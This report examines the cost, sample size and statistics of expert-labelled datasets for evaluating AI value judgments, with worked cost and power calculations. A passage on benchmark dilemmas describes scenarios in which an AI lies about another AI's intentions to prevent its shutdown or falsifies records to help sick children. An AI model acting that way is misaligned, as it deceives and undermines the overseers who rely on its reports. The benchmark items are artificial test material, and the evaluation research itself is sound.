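# Cost and sample size limits of expert-produced evaluation data for value judgments

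## Expert reference labels for value judgments and the statistics used to assess them

An evaluation of an AI model is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the model's answers. The rule is simple in arithmetic or programming, because an answer key exists or a computer can run the code. Tests of a model's value judgments have no such key. Their basic items are dilemmas, situations in which every available action sacrifices something of value. For example, a patient refuses the treatment that would save her life, or an assistant learns that keeping one user's secret will hurt someone else.

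Evaluators score an answer to a dilemma by comparing it with a reference label, which they often pay a specialist such as a moral philosopher, physician or safety researcher to supply. A good label takes hours of expensive specialist time, so collections of labelled dilemmas stay small. A fixed budget limits how many dilemmas experts can label, and that number limits which questions the data can settle.

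In 2026 the philosopher Joshua May of the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* that current tests do not prove moral competence in AI models. UAB's account of the paper gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision that requires such proof first.

### Why evaluators ask specialists

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that comparing a language model's moral judgments with a reference standard is a mistake for most hard cases. The paper draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, which holds that reasonable people disagree about moral problems once they are complicated enough, and it argues that such problems often have no single correct answer. Counting votes doesn't solve this, because different ways of counting give different winners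 and the combined verdicts can contradict one another. The paper proposes asking instead whether a model's verdict falls within the range of reasonable ones, whether the model gives adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Of the 69 papers it surveyed on the moral abilities of language models, 52 used a reference standard, ranging from crowd workers' votes to expert opinion, and only 10 checked whether verdicts were reasonable.

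This argument counts against there being a single right answer, but experts still have to decide which verdicts are unreasonable and which reasons are adequate.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychology of expertise to argue for taking reference labels from specialists rather than from a few hundred members of the public. Several of the researchers work for Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations from expert judgment, so they have a stake in the answer. They cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy when a field contains regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Diagnosis arguably meets these conditions. Value conflicts meet them less clearly, because a philosopher can study the ethics of lying for twenty years without ever getting an experimental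 result. Philosophers do get criticism from colleagues, and Goldfarb and colleagues favour experts whose work exposes their conclusions to such challenge. The case for using philosophers therefore seems stronger for listing considerations and catching bad arguments than for saying what to do.

### One dilemma, three labels

*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of moral dilemmas with expert-written scoring criteria. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children if it bent the reporting rules.

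A language model wrote the first draft of the medicine case, so experts spend most of their time on labeling it and hardly any on writing the story. The case belongs to a family of dilemmas that Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated for *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* They started with 1,040 one-line questions, such as whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions to stop people from shutting that AI off, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each into ten dilemmas with different settings. In one dilemma similar to the medicine case, an AI discovers that another is overstating how well an experimental drug works, and terminally ill children will die without the drug. The MoReBench team also had a model rewrite some dilemmas at 300 to 400 words, adding named people, conflicting loyalties, legal risk and time pressure, and ending on the same two-way question. The team then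 filtered out offensive material, and the philosophers could decline any scenario they thought harmful.

The simplest label is a verdict, which names the preferred action, such as "do not bend the reporting rules" in the medicine case. The model earns one point if its answer matches. Verdicts are quick to score, but they leave out the reasoning, which is most of what a philosopher would care about. A refusal based only on the rules earns the same point as one that takes into account the other patients waiting for the medicine. Choosing at random between two actions would also earn the point half the time.

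A weighted rubric records the reasons behind an expert's judgment. In MoReBench, an expert writes at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, all of them checkable statements about what a response contains. Each criterion has a nonzero weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert then splits criteria that test two things at once, merges duplicates, adds what is missing and questions the weights, and the research team looks over the result. The reviewers' instructions discuss the case of an AI that could lie to save thousands of sick children. They caution that a rubric that simply rewards the lie may miss a long-run benefit of honesty, since an AI that reports another AI's deception can strengthen human trust in AI.

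Here is an invented miniature in the same format, with the third criterion adapted from that instruction, applied to one imaginary response:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the conflict between honest reporting and helping the children | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Considers the patients who would go without the medicine | +3 | No | 0 |
| Notes that honest reporting by AI systems strengthens people's trust in them | +2 | Yes | 2 |
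| Proposes a permitted route, such as an urgent request to a human supervisor | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends falsifying the records in secret | −3 | No | 3 |

The response gets points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids. Here it gets 10 of the 13 available points, or 77 out of 100. In practice, another language model, the automated judge, marks each criterion yes or no.

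A rubric can leave the choice of action open. MoReBench instructed experts to write criteria that fit most good answers, whichever side those answers take. To test this, the team had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance.

The third product is the distribution of a panel's votes. If ten specialists consider the medicine case independently, and seven would follow the rules while three would bend them, the label is the 70-to-30 split.

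Many evaluators then reduce the split to a single verdict. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert settle each disputed item. If the same dispute keeps recurring, they suspect their instructions and revise them. If the experts disagree fundamentally, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Medical researchers have done something similar for decades when no single test can establish a diagnosis. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 such studies in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Of the 63 that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. Only 29 of the 81 reported how they handled disagreement. Some added an expert to break ties, some took a majority, and one counted the disease as absent whenever the panel disagreed. This precedent is less helpful than it seems, because a patient either has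 heart failure or doesn't, and the panel can be wrong about it. In the medicine dilemma, there may be no such fact for the seven experts in the majority to be right about, and a correct description may have to include the three dissenters.

Because it kept the split in physicians' answers, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) could compare how much physicians disagreed on each clinical case with how much a model's own choices varied over ten repeated queries. The models mostly gave the same answer every time, even on cases that divided the doctors, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. This isn't obviously a fault. A model that reproduced a 70–30 split would sometimes give identical patients different advice, and Snoswell and colleagues count consistency among the marks of a reasonable agent. It seems more worrying if a model gives the patient no hint that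 doctors disagree, and repeated choices alone can't show whether it does.

### Four statistics

Whichever label evaluators choose, they get an average score over a limited number of dilemmas. Four statistics describe how far to trust that score.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating an evaluation's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, so another draw would have given a somewhat different score. If a model matches the expert verdict on 70 of 100 dilemmas, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 61 to 79. Halving the error takes four times as many dilemmas, so precision quickly gets expensive. The calculation assumes that the dilemmas are independent, which ten stories based on the same seed question may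 not be.

Statistical power is the probability that an evaluation detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. For example, one model might match the experts on 70 percent of all possible dilemmas and another on 80 percent. Evaluators draw 100 dilemmas, treat the two scores as independent and use the usual 5 percent threshold, which means accepting a false alarm one time in twenty when the models don't differ. They will detect this ten-point gap fewer than four times in ten. With 300 dilemmas they will detect it about eight times in ten, which is the standard target. When power is low, a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models perform equally well. MoReBench's check on opposite conclusions used 30 dilemmas, so it is decent evidence against a large tilt towards one side but weak evidence against a small one.

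The same calculation can be reversed to find the minimum detectable effect, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as "the smallest difference the experiment can reliably distinguish from noise". This is the natural figure to compute when the dilemmas already exist and there is no money for more. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions and one answer per question from each of two models, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 percentage points at 80 percent power, so a real improvement of 8 points would usually go undetected. If each model answers every question ten times and the evaluator averages the results, the figure falls to 7.5 points. The repeated answers need no further expert labels, but they reduce only the noise in the models' own answers, not the noise from which questions happened to be in the set.

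Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different experts label the same items. Raw agreement overstates it, because two experts who both usually say "follow the rules" will often agree by chance. Suppose two experts each give that verdict on 70 of 100 dilemmas, and they agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 58, so they agreed on 22 more dilemmas than expected, out of a possible 42. Cohen's kappa is 22 divided by 42, or 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger panels, and the intraclass correlation serves a similar purpose for numerical ratings.

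An agreement statistic covers only the task the raters performed. Two experts in the MoReBench study reached a kappa of 0.75 when they judged whether model responses met the criteria. So people can apply a finished rubric in much the same way, but the kappa doesn't measure whether a second philosopher would have written a similar rubric from scratch. Low reliability can come from vague instructions, which more work will fix, or from real moral disagreement, which more work will only measure better.

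The same budget has to cover labels for new dilemmas, which shrink the standard error, and additional experts' labels for old dilemmas, which show how much a label depends on who wrote it.

### Claims about more capable models

People argue about whether value judgments get better or worse as models become more capable. Some research can describe changes without expert labels. Chiu and colleagues measured which values models prioritize when they have to choose, and found that larger and smaller models of one family mostly share their priorities, with exceptions such as Llama 4 and Gemma 3. Across ten models, the more capable ones also ranked values more similarly between choices that affected humans and choices that affected other AIs. Neither result shows that any model's priorities improved, because judging improvement requires a standard, which reference labels provide.

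MoReBench scored the written reasoning of 14 models from 2025 against expert rubrics and found no obvious relationship between those scores and general ability. Correlations with four popular benchmarks ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and the largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families compared by size. MoReBench suggests that smaller models may spell out more steps and so meet more criteria. After a correction for length, the largest model led in four of the five families. With only 14 models, the correlations are also imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so it can't show whether capability makes no difference or helps a lot.

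The choice of task matters as much as the sample size. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reused 100 of the same dilemmas. Three frontier models scored about 15 points higher than four small ones on ordinary open-ended answers, but the gap nearly disappeared when the models wrote rubrics, as the philosophers had done. The frontier models' rubrics covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' content, and the small models' covered 81 to 86 percent. Small models may be able to identify more moral considerations than they include in their answers. Or a long list of criteria may cover most considerations simply because it is broad, in which case the test is too easy to separate the models.

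Zhu and Lazar also report that 44 percent of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should fit most good answers. Rewriting rubrics to follow the rule raised model scores by 18.4 points on average. If every model gained equally, their ranking would not change, but conclusions about how well models reason would change a great deal. The standard error does not capture this kind of shift, because it measures variation from sampling the dilemmas and is calculated as if the labels were correct. Using ten times as many dilemmas with the same fault in their rubrics would have produced the same low score with a smaller standard error.

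## What one expert-labelled dilemma costs

Repairing a faulty rubric and labelling a new dilemma both take expert hours, and the per-item cost limits how much of either a team can afford. This cost is everything the team spends to get one usable labelled dilemma, including the reviewer's time, the fee of any company that supplied the experts, and the hours spent on dilemmas the team later threw away.

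### The cost equation

A simple formula for the per-item cost is

C = L / (s × y) + F / N

where:

- C is the per-item cost.
- L is the average expert pay for one candidate dilemma. To get it, take each stage of the work (writing, labelling, review, discussion, and adjudication, in which a further expert settles disputes). Multiply the number of experts by the hours each one spends and by their hourly pay, then add up the stages.
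- s is the payout share, the fraction of the client's money that reaches the experts. It equals 1 for a team that hires experts directly.
- y is the yield, the share of candidate dilemmas that survive expert review and enter the final set.
- F is the fixed cost of recruiting and training experts and writing their instructions.
- N is the number of usable dilemmas in the finished set.

If half the candidates fail, the team pays for two candidates to get one usable dilemma, which is why we divide by y. The vendor's fee works the same way. If experts receive $65 of every $100 the client spends, $65 of expert work costs the client $100.

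*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail about its own labelling to estimate the cost of a real project. The study examined how well papers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, describe the people who label their data. At least two of the team's 12 readers independently filled in 26 categories for each paper. They then discussed their differences, and a third reader settled any that remained. The professors contributed about 10 hours, and the postdoctoral researchers, PhD students and master's students about 50 hours per group, for a total of roughly 160 hours. At standard German academic pay, this came to about €6,300, or €39 an hour.

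The team started with 61 papers and kept 41, a yield of 67 percent. Pay came to about €103 per candidate paper, or €154 per usable one. No vendor took a fee, and the readers were academics and students answering factual questions about published papers. Hired specialists working on moral dilemmas would probably cost more per hour and need more hours.

### Hourly pay in 2025 and 2026

Most public figures on expert pay come from companies that recruit specialists to write and grade material for AI developers. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, gives rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. A listing on the site of Mercor, a recruiting company, offers emergency physicians $100 to $200 an hour. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*,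 by the newsletter writer gadallon, reports that Mercor offered physicians and physician assistants $200 an hour for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes, finance experts $150 an hour, and biology PhDs with laboratory experience $60 to $80.

Rates for the same profession can also differ widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the rates that platforms advertise and takes the median for each kind of work. On December 4, 2026, the median for medicine and nursing was $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. For law, platform medians ranged from $20 to $141. The category closest to a safety researcher's work is testing AI systems for safety problems. Its median across all platforms was $90 for jobs open to US residents, and individual platforms ranged from $50 to $150.

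Some of these gaps probably arise because "medicine and nursing" covers different jobs, from giving a specialist's opinion to routinely checking medical text. The platforms also recruit in different countries. And actual earnings can differ from the advertised rate, especially when the advertisement says "up to". So it makes more sense to budget with a range of rates than with a single price for a physician's hour.

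Averages give a steadier starting point. The newsletter Data Phoenix reported that Mercor's contractors averaged $85 an hour when the company raised money in October 2025. Elsewhere on its site, Mercor gives an average contracted rate of $90, and its list of press coverage gives an average of more than $95. All three figures may well come from the company, which has an interest in attracting experts. They also cover every kind of work from law to software, so they are weak evidence of what a moral philosopher would accept. The biology PhDs at $60 to $80 may be a better comparison, because they too are mostly academics without a lawyer's outside earnings.

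Higher pay doesn't show better moral judgment. A civil rights attorney can charge $400 an hour because clients would pay that for legal work. A philosopher might label a dilemma between honesty and kindness equally well for a quarter of the price. A team would have less choice about whom to hire if the dilemma depended on what the law allows.

### What the client pays

When a vendor recruits the experts, the client pays more than their hourly wage. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that the vendor Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, including the money it passes on to contractors. About 91 percent came from companies that build large AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of the same reporting on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, reports that about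 two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

Mercor's own statements allow a rough check on the share of revenue it pays out. In May 2026, *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) reported that the company was paying out over $2 million a day and had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue. Two million a day is $730 million a year, or 73 percent of $1 billion, and the share would be lower if revenue was already well above $1 billion. Sacra's *Mercor*, a research page for investors, puts the share at 60 to 70 percent. But Sacra also estimates that annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October 2026. Mercor's site now lists payouts of $4 million or more a day, which would be closer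 to half of that revenue. These figures are rounded minimums and estimates from different dates, so the mismatch may not mean much.

A payout share of 0.65 seems a reasonable working figure. At that share, the client pays about $131 for each hour an expert is paid $85. At a share of 0.5, the client would pay $170.

The price could go up even if experts earn no more. Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. If the experts' share of the price fell to match, an hour for which the expert earns $85 would cost the client about $157 in 2027 and $193 in 2030. The company attributes the expected rise in margin partly to a different mix of business, so the price for the same expert may not rise that much.

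For its fee, the vendor finds the experts, checks their credentials and pays them. The checks matter for reference labels because a vote from someone pretending to be a physician is worse than no vote, and gadallon reports that people already buy and sell contractor accounts for this kind of work. A university team that hires colleagues directly avoids the fee but has to do the vetting and paperwork itself. In the equation, hiring directly raises s to 1 but also raises F.

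### A vote by 25 physicians

The cheapest of three illustrative designs collects votes without written reasons. Suppose 25 physicians each spend three minutes reading a clinical dilemma and choosing an action, at $150 an hour. The panel size, time and rate are assumptions. The physicians spend 75 minutes in total, which costs about $190 in pay, or $7.50 a vote. With a payout share of 0.65, the client pays about $290.

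The hourly rate is uncertain, but the cost is easy to recalculate for other rates. At Mercor's pay range for emergency physicians, the 75 minutes of physician time per dilemma would cost $125 to $250. At Invisible's median of $37 an hour for medicine and nursing, it would cost $46, though it isn't clear that this rate would attract 25 practising physicians.

Three minutes per case is harder to defend. An adult reads around 240 words a minute, so a short clinical case leaves plenty of time to think. But a 400-word scenario like those in MoReBench takes about 100 seconds to read, which leaves 80 seconds to weigh a patient's wishes against her survival. Six minutes may be more realistic for a case that long, which would double the pay to $375.

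A team would recruit each physician to label many dilemmas. At three minutes per dilemma, each of the 25 would work for five hours to label 100. There may also be fixed costs, such as paid trials. One Mercor contractor whom gadallon describes earned $300 for a trial that consisted of grading AI answers against rubrics. A similar trial for all 25 physicians would cost $7,500 before any real voting began. Spread over 100 dilemmas, this adds $75 to each, a 40 percent increase on the $190. Over 1,000 dilemmas, it adds $7.50 to each.

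Small sets are therefore expensive per dilemma as well as imprecise. The cost per dilemma rises further if experts leave early and the team has to train replacements. Mercor pays about $14 million a week to 30,000 active contractors, or some $470 each, which is roughly five hours of work at $90 an hour. When people work so few hours a week on a platform, it takes a long time to recover the cost of a day of training. But some of this expense may already be in the vendor's fee, and a budget that adds the vendor's recruiting costs to the fee would count them twice.

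### A rubric by two philosophers

A rubric needs fewer people but more time from each. If we assume that one philosopher spends two hours writing it and a second spends one hour reviewing it, both at $85 an hour, they earn $255 in total and the client pays about $390.

If a rubric has at least 20 criteria, as in MoReBench, a writer with two hours has at most six minutes to think of each criterion, word it so that someone else can check it, and choose its weight. A reviewer with one hour has at most three minutes to split each criterion, merge it with another or question its weight. These times seem short for an unfamiliar dilemma, though a philosopher who has already written thirty rubrics about AI honesty will work faster. If both stages took twice as long, pay would total $510 and the client would be charged about $785.

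The Information has also reported on a project of similar size, in which OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, according to someone involved. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost about $200 in pay. For one question, biologists had to compare laboratory methods for measuring how genetic variants change gene activity, and recommend one for a budget of under $50,000. Other questions covered medicine, law and linguistics.

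That makes two hours a plausible time for one specialist to write one careful text, but it is weaker evidence about rubrics. A philosopher writing a rubric has to anticipate what other people's good answers would contain, including answers that reach the opposite conclusion, while a biologist answering a question gives the best answer available. A second specialist's review would add to the $200.

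The philosophers' hourly rate could matter as much as the time they take. Three hours cost $180 to $240 at the biology PhDs' rate of $60 to $80 an hour, and $270 at the $90 median for AI safety testing. If the dilemma needed a civil rights attorney at $400 an hour, three hours would cost $1,200, nearly as much as a full deliberation among five cheaper experts.

Some of the work is never billed, such as the MoReBench team's own check of each rubric. If a salaried researcher spends half an hour on this at $50 an hour, each dilemma costs another $25, even though the university would have paid the salary anyway. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did count such hours, and several of their readers also co-wrote the paper. Leaving out a team's own time can make an expert set look much cheaper than it would be for anyone who had to hire people to build it.

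### Five experts who deliberate

In deliberation, panel members exchange reasons and may change their labels. Suppose five experts each spend 45 minutes reading the dilemma and labelling it alone, 75 minutes discussing it, and 30 minutes revising their labels and writing down their reasons. Also assuming a rate of $100 an hour, these 12.5 hours cost $1,250 in pay and about $1,920 at the client's price.

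The discussion accounts for half of this cost, because everyone is paid while one person talks. Each extra minute costs more than $8. The process produces five revised labels at $250 each, compared with $7.50 for a physician's quick vote. The five labels are no longer independent, since the experts have heard one another.

The project by Kunilovskaya and colleagues is a useful test of this design because it also involved discussion and adjudication. Their readers spent about 2.6 hours per candidate paper, a fifth of the 12.5 hours assumed here, mostly because there were two or three readers instead of five and they discussed only the points on which they disagreed. At the German team's pay of €39 an hour, 12.5 hours would cost about €490. So $1,250 per dilemma looks plausible for specialists hired on the open market who discuss every case in full, but academics on their normal salaries could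 do the same work for less than half that.

Most of the medical panels that Bertens and colleagues reviewed were smaller. Three experts working the same hours would cost $750 and two would cost $500, though a panel of two can only agree or split evenly.

Discussing only the disputed dilemmas also saves money. In the five-person design, the individual labels cost $375 and everything after them costs $875. If 40 percent of the dilemmas went to discussion, the average cost per dilemma would fall from $1,250 to $725. The actual saving depends on the material. Readers who extract facts from papers agree most of the time, but evaluators choose value dilemmas because reasonable people disagree about them, so most might need discussion. All five experts could also give the same first label because they missed the same consideration, which a discussion might have brought up.

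Other deliberating bodies organize the work differently, so their budgets would need adjusting before they could be used to check this estimate. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Three half-hour rounds with five experts would take 7.5 hours of expert time, or $750 at the same rate, and the five would not need to be free at the same time. Hospital ethics committees often draw on staff whose salaries come out of another budget. A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public, often for several weekends on a single question, and pays for their travel and accommodation as well as for the experts who brief them, so its cost per question would be a poor guide to the cost of one dilemma in a set of a hundred.

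All of these bodies need someone to run them, and the $1,250 doesn't include that person's time. A chair who spends three hours per dilemma preparing the material, leading the discussion and writing up the result would add $300 at $100 an hour. But a panel that meets for a whole day can reduce the cost per dilemma by working through several related ones without going over the same background each time. It's hard to say which correction is larger.

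### The price of rejected dilemmas

So far every candidate has survived. In practice some dilemmas turn out to have an obvious answer, leave out a fact that the decision depends on, or repeat another dilemma with different names. Here is what rejection does to the three designs, with a payout share of 0.65 and without fixed costs:

| Design (assumed hours and rates) | Expert hours per candidate | Expert pay, no rejections | Client's price, no rejections | Client's price, 80% yield | Client's price, 50% yield |
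|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians vote for 3 minutes each at $150 an hour | 1.25 | $190 | $290 | $360 | $580 |
| One philosopher writes a rubric and another reviews it at $85 an hour | 3 | $255 | $390 | $490 | $780 |
| Five experts deliberate for 2.5 hours each at $100 an hour | 12.5 | $1,250 | $1,920 | $2,400 | $3,850 |

In expert pay alone, an 80 percent yield raises the three figures to about $235, $320 and $1,560.

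Reliably detecting a ten-point gap between two models takes 300 dilemmas. At an 80 percent yield, these would cost a client about $108,000 with the physicians' votes, $147,000 with the rubrics and $720,000 with the deliberating panel. Rubrics award partial credit, so their scores may vary less from one dilemma to the next, and fewer dilemmas might be enough. Halving the standard error would take four times as many dilemmas, and those 1,200 would cost nearly $2.9 million with the deliberating panel.

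The table assumes the worst case, in which experts finish all their work on a dilemma before anyone rejects it. At an 80 percent yield, the rubric design loses one dilemma for every four that survive. Rejecting that dilemma after the review adds $64 in pay to each surviving rubric, while rejecting it after the first philosopher has read the scenario for ten minutes adds less than $4. MoReBench let its philosophers decline harmful scenarios, so at least some of its rejections cost little. An early check saves even more with a deliberating panel, where a flaw noticed only after the discussion wastes $1,250.

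Screening candidates without experts can also lower the cost. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues drew papers at random from NLP conferences and journals, 36 percent contained human annotation that they could analyse. When they first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator" and "crowdsourcing", 82 percent did. If each candidate costs the same to process, an increase of that size cuts the cost of a usable item by more than half. The search also changed which papers were included. On the features where the two samples clearly differed, the average difference was about five percentage points.

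Dropping items that annotators can't agree on could do more harm with dilemmas than with factual questions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues dropped some papers from their own hand-labelled set because even a third reader could not settle how many annotation tasks they contained. That is reasonable when the question has a factual answer and the paper is unclear. But if a team drops every dilemma on which its experts still disagree after discussion, it removes many of the real value conflicts and keeps the easy cases. The remaining labels would look reliable, but the team would have paid for the most informative dilemmas and then discarded them. It would be better to keep these dilemmas and use the split in the votes as the label, which would also raise the share of paid-for dilemmas that are usable.

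### What papers disclose about pay

Real numbers to replace these assumptions are scarce. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 NLP papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90 percent of the tasks, the annotators' expertise for 87 percent and the number of items for 86 percent. They described training for only 19 percent and released guidelines detailed enough to repeat the work for 34 percent. Papers also often omit pay, and studies in which people grade model output omit it more often than studies that build a dataset.

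A paper that mentions pay may still not give enough detail to work out a cost. Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated a completeness score that counts whether a paper reports compensation but doesn't separately require the hourly rate. Their sample may also make reporting in the field look more complete than it is, because they searched for papers that mention annotation prominently. They caution that annotators may have been paid even when a paper doesn't mention it.

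*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) gives pay information for its crowdworkers but not for its expert. The study compared several kinds of annotators on German restaurant reviews, and it reports paying crowdworkers £9 an hour. The expert was a PhD student who checked 1,000 texts. The paper describes the student's experience and counts the annotations accepted, revised and removed, but doesn't mention the student's pay or hours. That is understandable, since a doctoral student's time is covered by a salary or stipend and isn't billed separately. But it means readers can estimate the price of the crowdworkers' labels and not the expert's, in a study about whether better annotation justifies the extra effort.

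Most expert sets of value dilemmas also seem to be published without their cost. Some of the reasons are probably innocent. Authors may regard pay as a matter for the ethics board, and vendors may treat their prices as confidential. A checklist might not be enough to change this. The main NLP conferences introduced one in 2022 that includes questions about annotation, and reporting kept improving afterwards, but more slowly than before.

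The missing information would not take up much space. A team could state the hours and pay at each stage, how many candidates there were and how many were kept, and any vendor's fee. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reported their readers' hours and the total cost in one paragraph of an appendix.

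## How many dilemmas experts can produce and how much ground they cover

Even a team with unlimited money has to find its experts, train them and wait while they work. A simple formula estimates the wait:

T = E × H × y / h

where:

- T is the number of usable dilemmas the team finishes per week.
- E is the number of experts.
- H is the number of hours each expert works per week.
- y is the yield, as in the cost equation.
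- h is the number of expert hours one candidate takes, added up over everyone who works on it.

If 20 philosophers each work five hours a week, a rubric takes three hours to write and review, and 80 percent of candidate dilemmas are kept, they finish about 27 dilemmas a week (20 × 5 × 0.8 / 3). At that rate, 300 dilemmas take 11 weeks and 1,000 take about nine months. If the same people deliberated in groups of five, at 12.5 person-hours per candidate, they would finish about six a week, and 300 dilemmas would take most of a year.

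The formula is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone starts on the first day and that anyone can do any job.

### Finding and training the experts

Fifty-three experts wrote the 1,000 rubrics in *MoReBench*, which contain 23,018 criteria. The team wanted people with a PhD related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. Thirty-four held a doctorate, counting law degrees, and the other 19 had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience. Forty-four of the 53 came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

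The team reports paying well above local minimum wages, but does not give an hourly rate or say how long a rubric took. An even split would have given each expert about 19 rubrics to write and 19 to review. At three hours per dilemma, that would take each expert 57 hours, or 11 weeks at five hours a week. At six hours per dilemma, it would take 113 hours, or 23 weeks.

The real workload was probably less even, because MoReBench assigned reviews only to experts who had already shown they could write good rubrics. This rule can slow a project considerably. Suppose only four of the 20 philosophers in the example qualify as reviewers. The other 16 write 40 rubrics a week, but the four can review only 20, of which 16 pass. Hiring more writers would only add to the backlog. The shortage of reviewers is worst at the start of a project, when nobody has written enough rubrics to qualify.

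Training also delays the first usable label. For experts who work five hours a week, a day of instruction takes more than a week and a half. If they all then write rubrics for the same five dilemmas to compare their standards, this takes two more weeks and the team covers only those five.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* introduces VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, and 25 US physicians voted on every one. The survey took each physician about an hour, so the 1,250 votes required only about 25 hours of work. But the responses came in between January 12 and June 21, 2026, at a rate of about one physician a week. Recruiting another physician to vote on the same dilemmas also adds votes without increasing the number of dilemmas.

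The physicians were unpaid, which the paper gives as a reason the panel was hard to enlarge. So five months is weak evidence about how fast a paying team could recruit. Paying the whole panel $150 an hour would have cost $3,750, which seems modest if it had saved even a few weeks.

An hour for 50 cases also allows only 72 seconds per case. One case concerns a premature newborn with severe bleeding in the brain, whose parents want treatment to continue while several clinicians consider it disproportionate. The text and the two options total about 175 words, which take about 44 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, leaving less than half a minute to decide whether to withdraw life support. The survey had no time limit, so some physicians may have taken longer, and a specialist who has met many such families may not need much time. Still, these votes are closer to first reactions than to considered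 judgments, and a team that wanted considered judgments would get fewer per hour.

### Candidates that experts reject

VALUEPRISM also shows how much rejection can slow a project. A language model wrote patient cases inspired by published ones. Software then removed near-duplicates, suggested revisions and checked that each case involved a real trade-off among four values of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. This produced 287 candidates, but the physicians had time to review only 110.

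The first reviewer could approve, edit or reject a case. A second physician, who didn't know the first reviewer's opinion, then approved or rejected it. The reviewers rejected 60 of the 110 cases and kept 50, a yield of 45 percent. Some rejected cases depended more on medical evidence than on values. Others could be settled by establishing who had authority to decide for the patient. Some were contrived, and some didn't fit the four values.

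If the 177 unread cases were as good as the ones the physicians read, they contained about 80 more usable dilemmas. Physician review therefore limited the number of dilemmas, and generating more drafts would not have helped. Physicians edited 24 of the 50 surviving drafts, typically changing 42 percent of the words in each.

Much of what philosophers write for an evaluation can also go unused. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared the moral reasoning of language models with that of philosophers and members of the public. For the second experiment, the team selected 30 stories from an unpublished pool of 351 and had a model rewrite them without morally loaded language. An independent moral philosopher then picked the best 12. The team recruited 12 philosophers through its own professional networks, and each responded to three of these scenarios. The comparison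 used only the best response to each scenario, leaving out 24 of the 36.

The team found assessors much more easily, recruiting 586 members of the public through an online platform. These assessors judged pairs of responses without knowing who or what had written them. The philosophers' responses did no better than the public's on any of the five skills measured, such as spotting the morally relevant features of a story or weighing their importance. This challenges the practice of paying specialists, but perhaps not very strongly. The public's responses were the best of several, and lay assessors may not reward what philosophers do well, just as non-chemists might not prefer the better chemistry answer. With only 12 scenarios, the study could also easily have missed a small advantage for the philosophers.

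### Checking the labels takes more expert time

Checking the quality of experts' labels takes more expert time. For one such check, MoReBench chose 30 dilemmas and assigned each one a conclusion at random. Six experts argued for these conclusions at three levels of quality, those of an average middle-school pupil, a college student and a trained philosopher. Five other experts wrote philosopher-level arguments for the opposite conclusions. Each argument was about 500 words long, so the 120 arguments came to about 60,000 words. If each argument took an hour, the experts could have produced 40 more rubrics in the same time.

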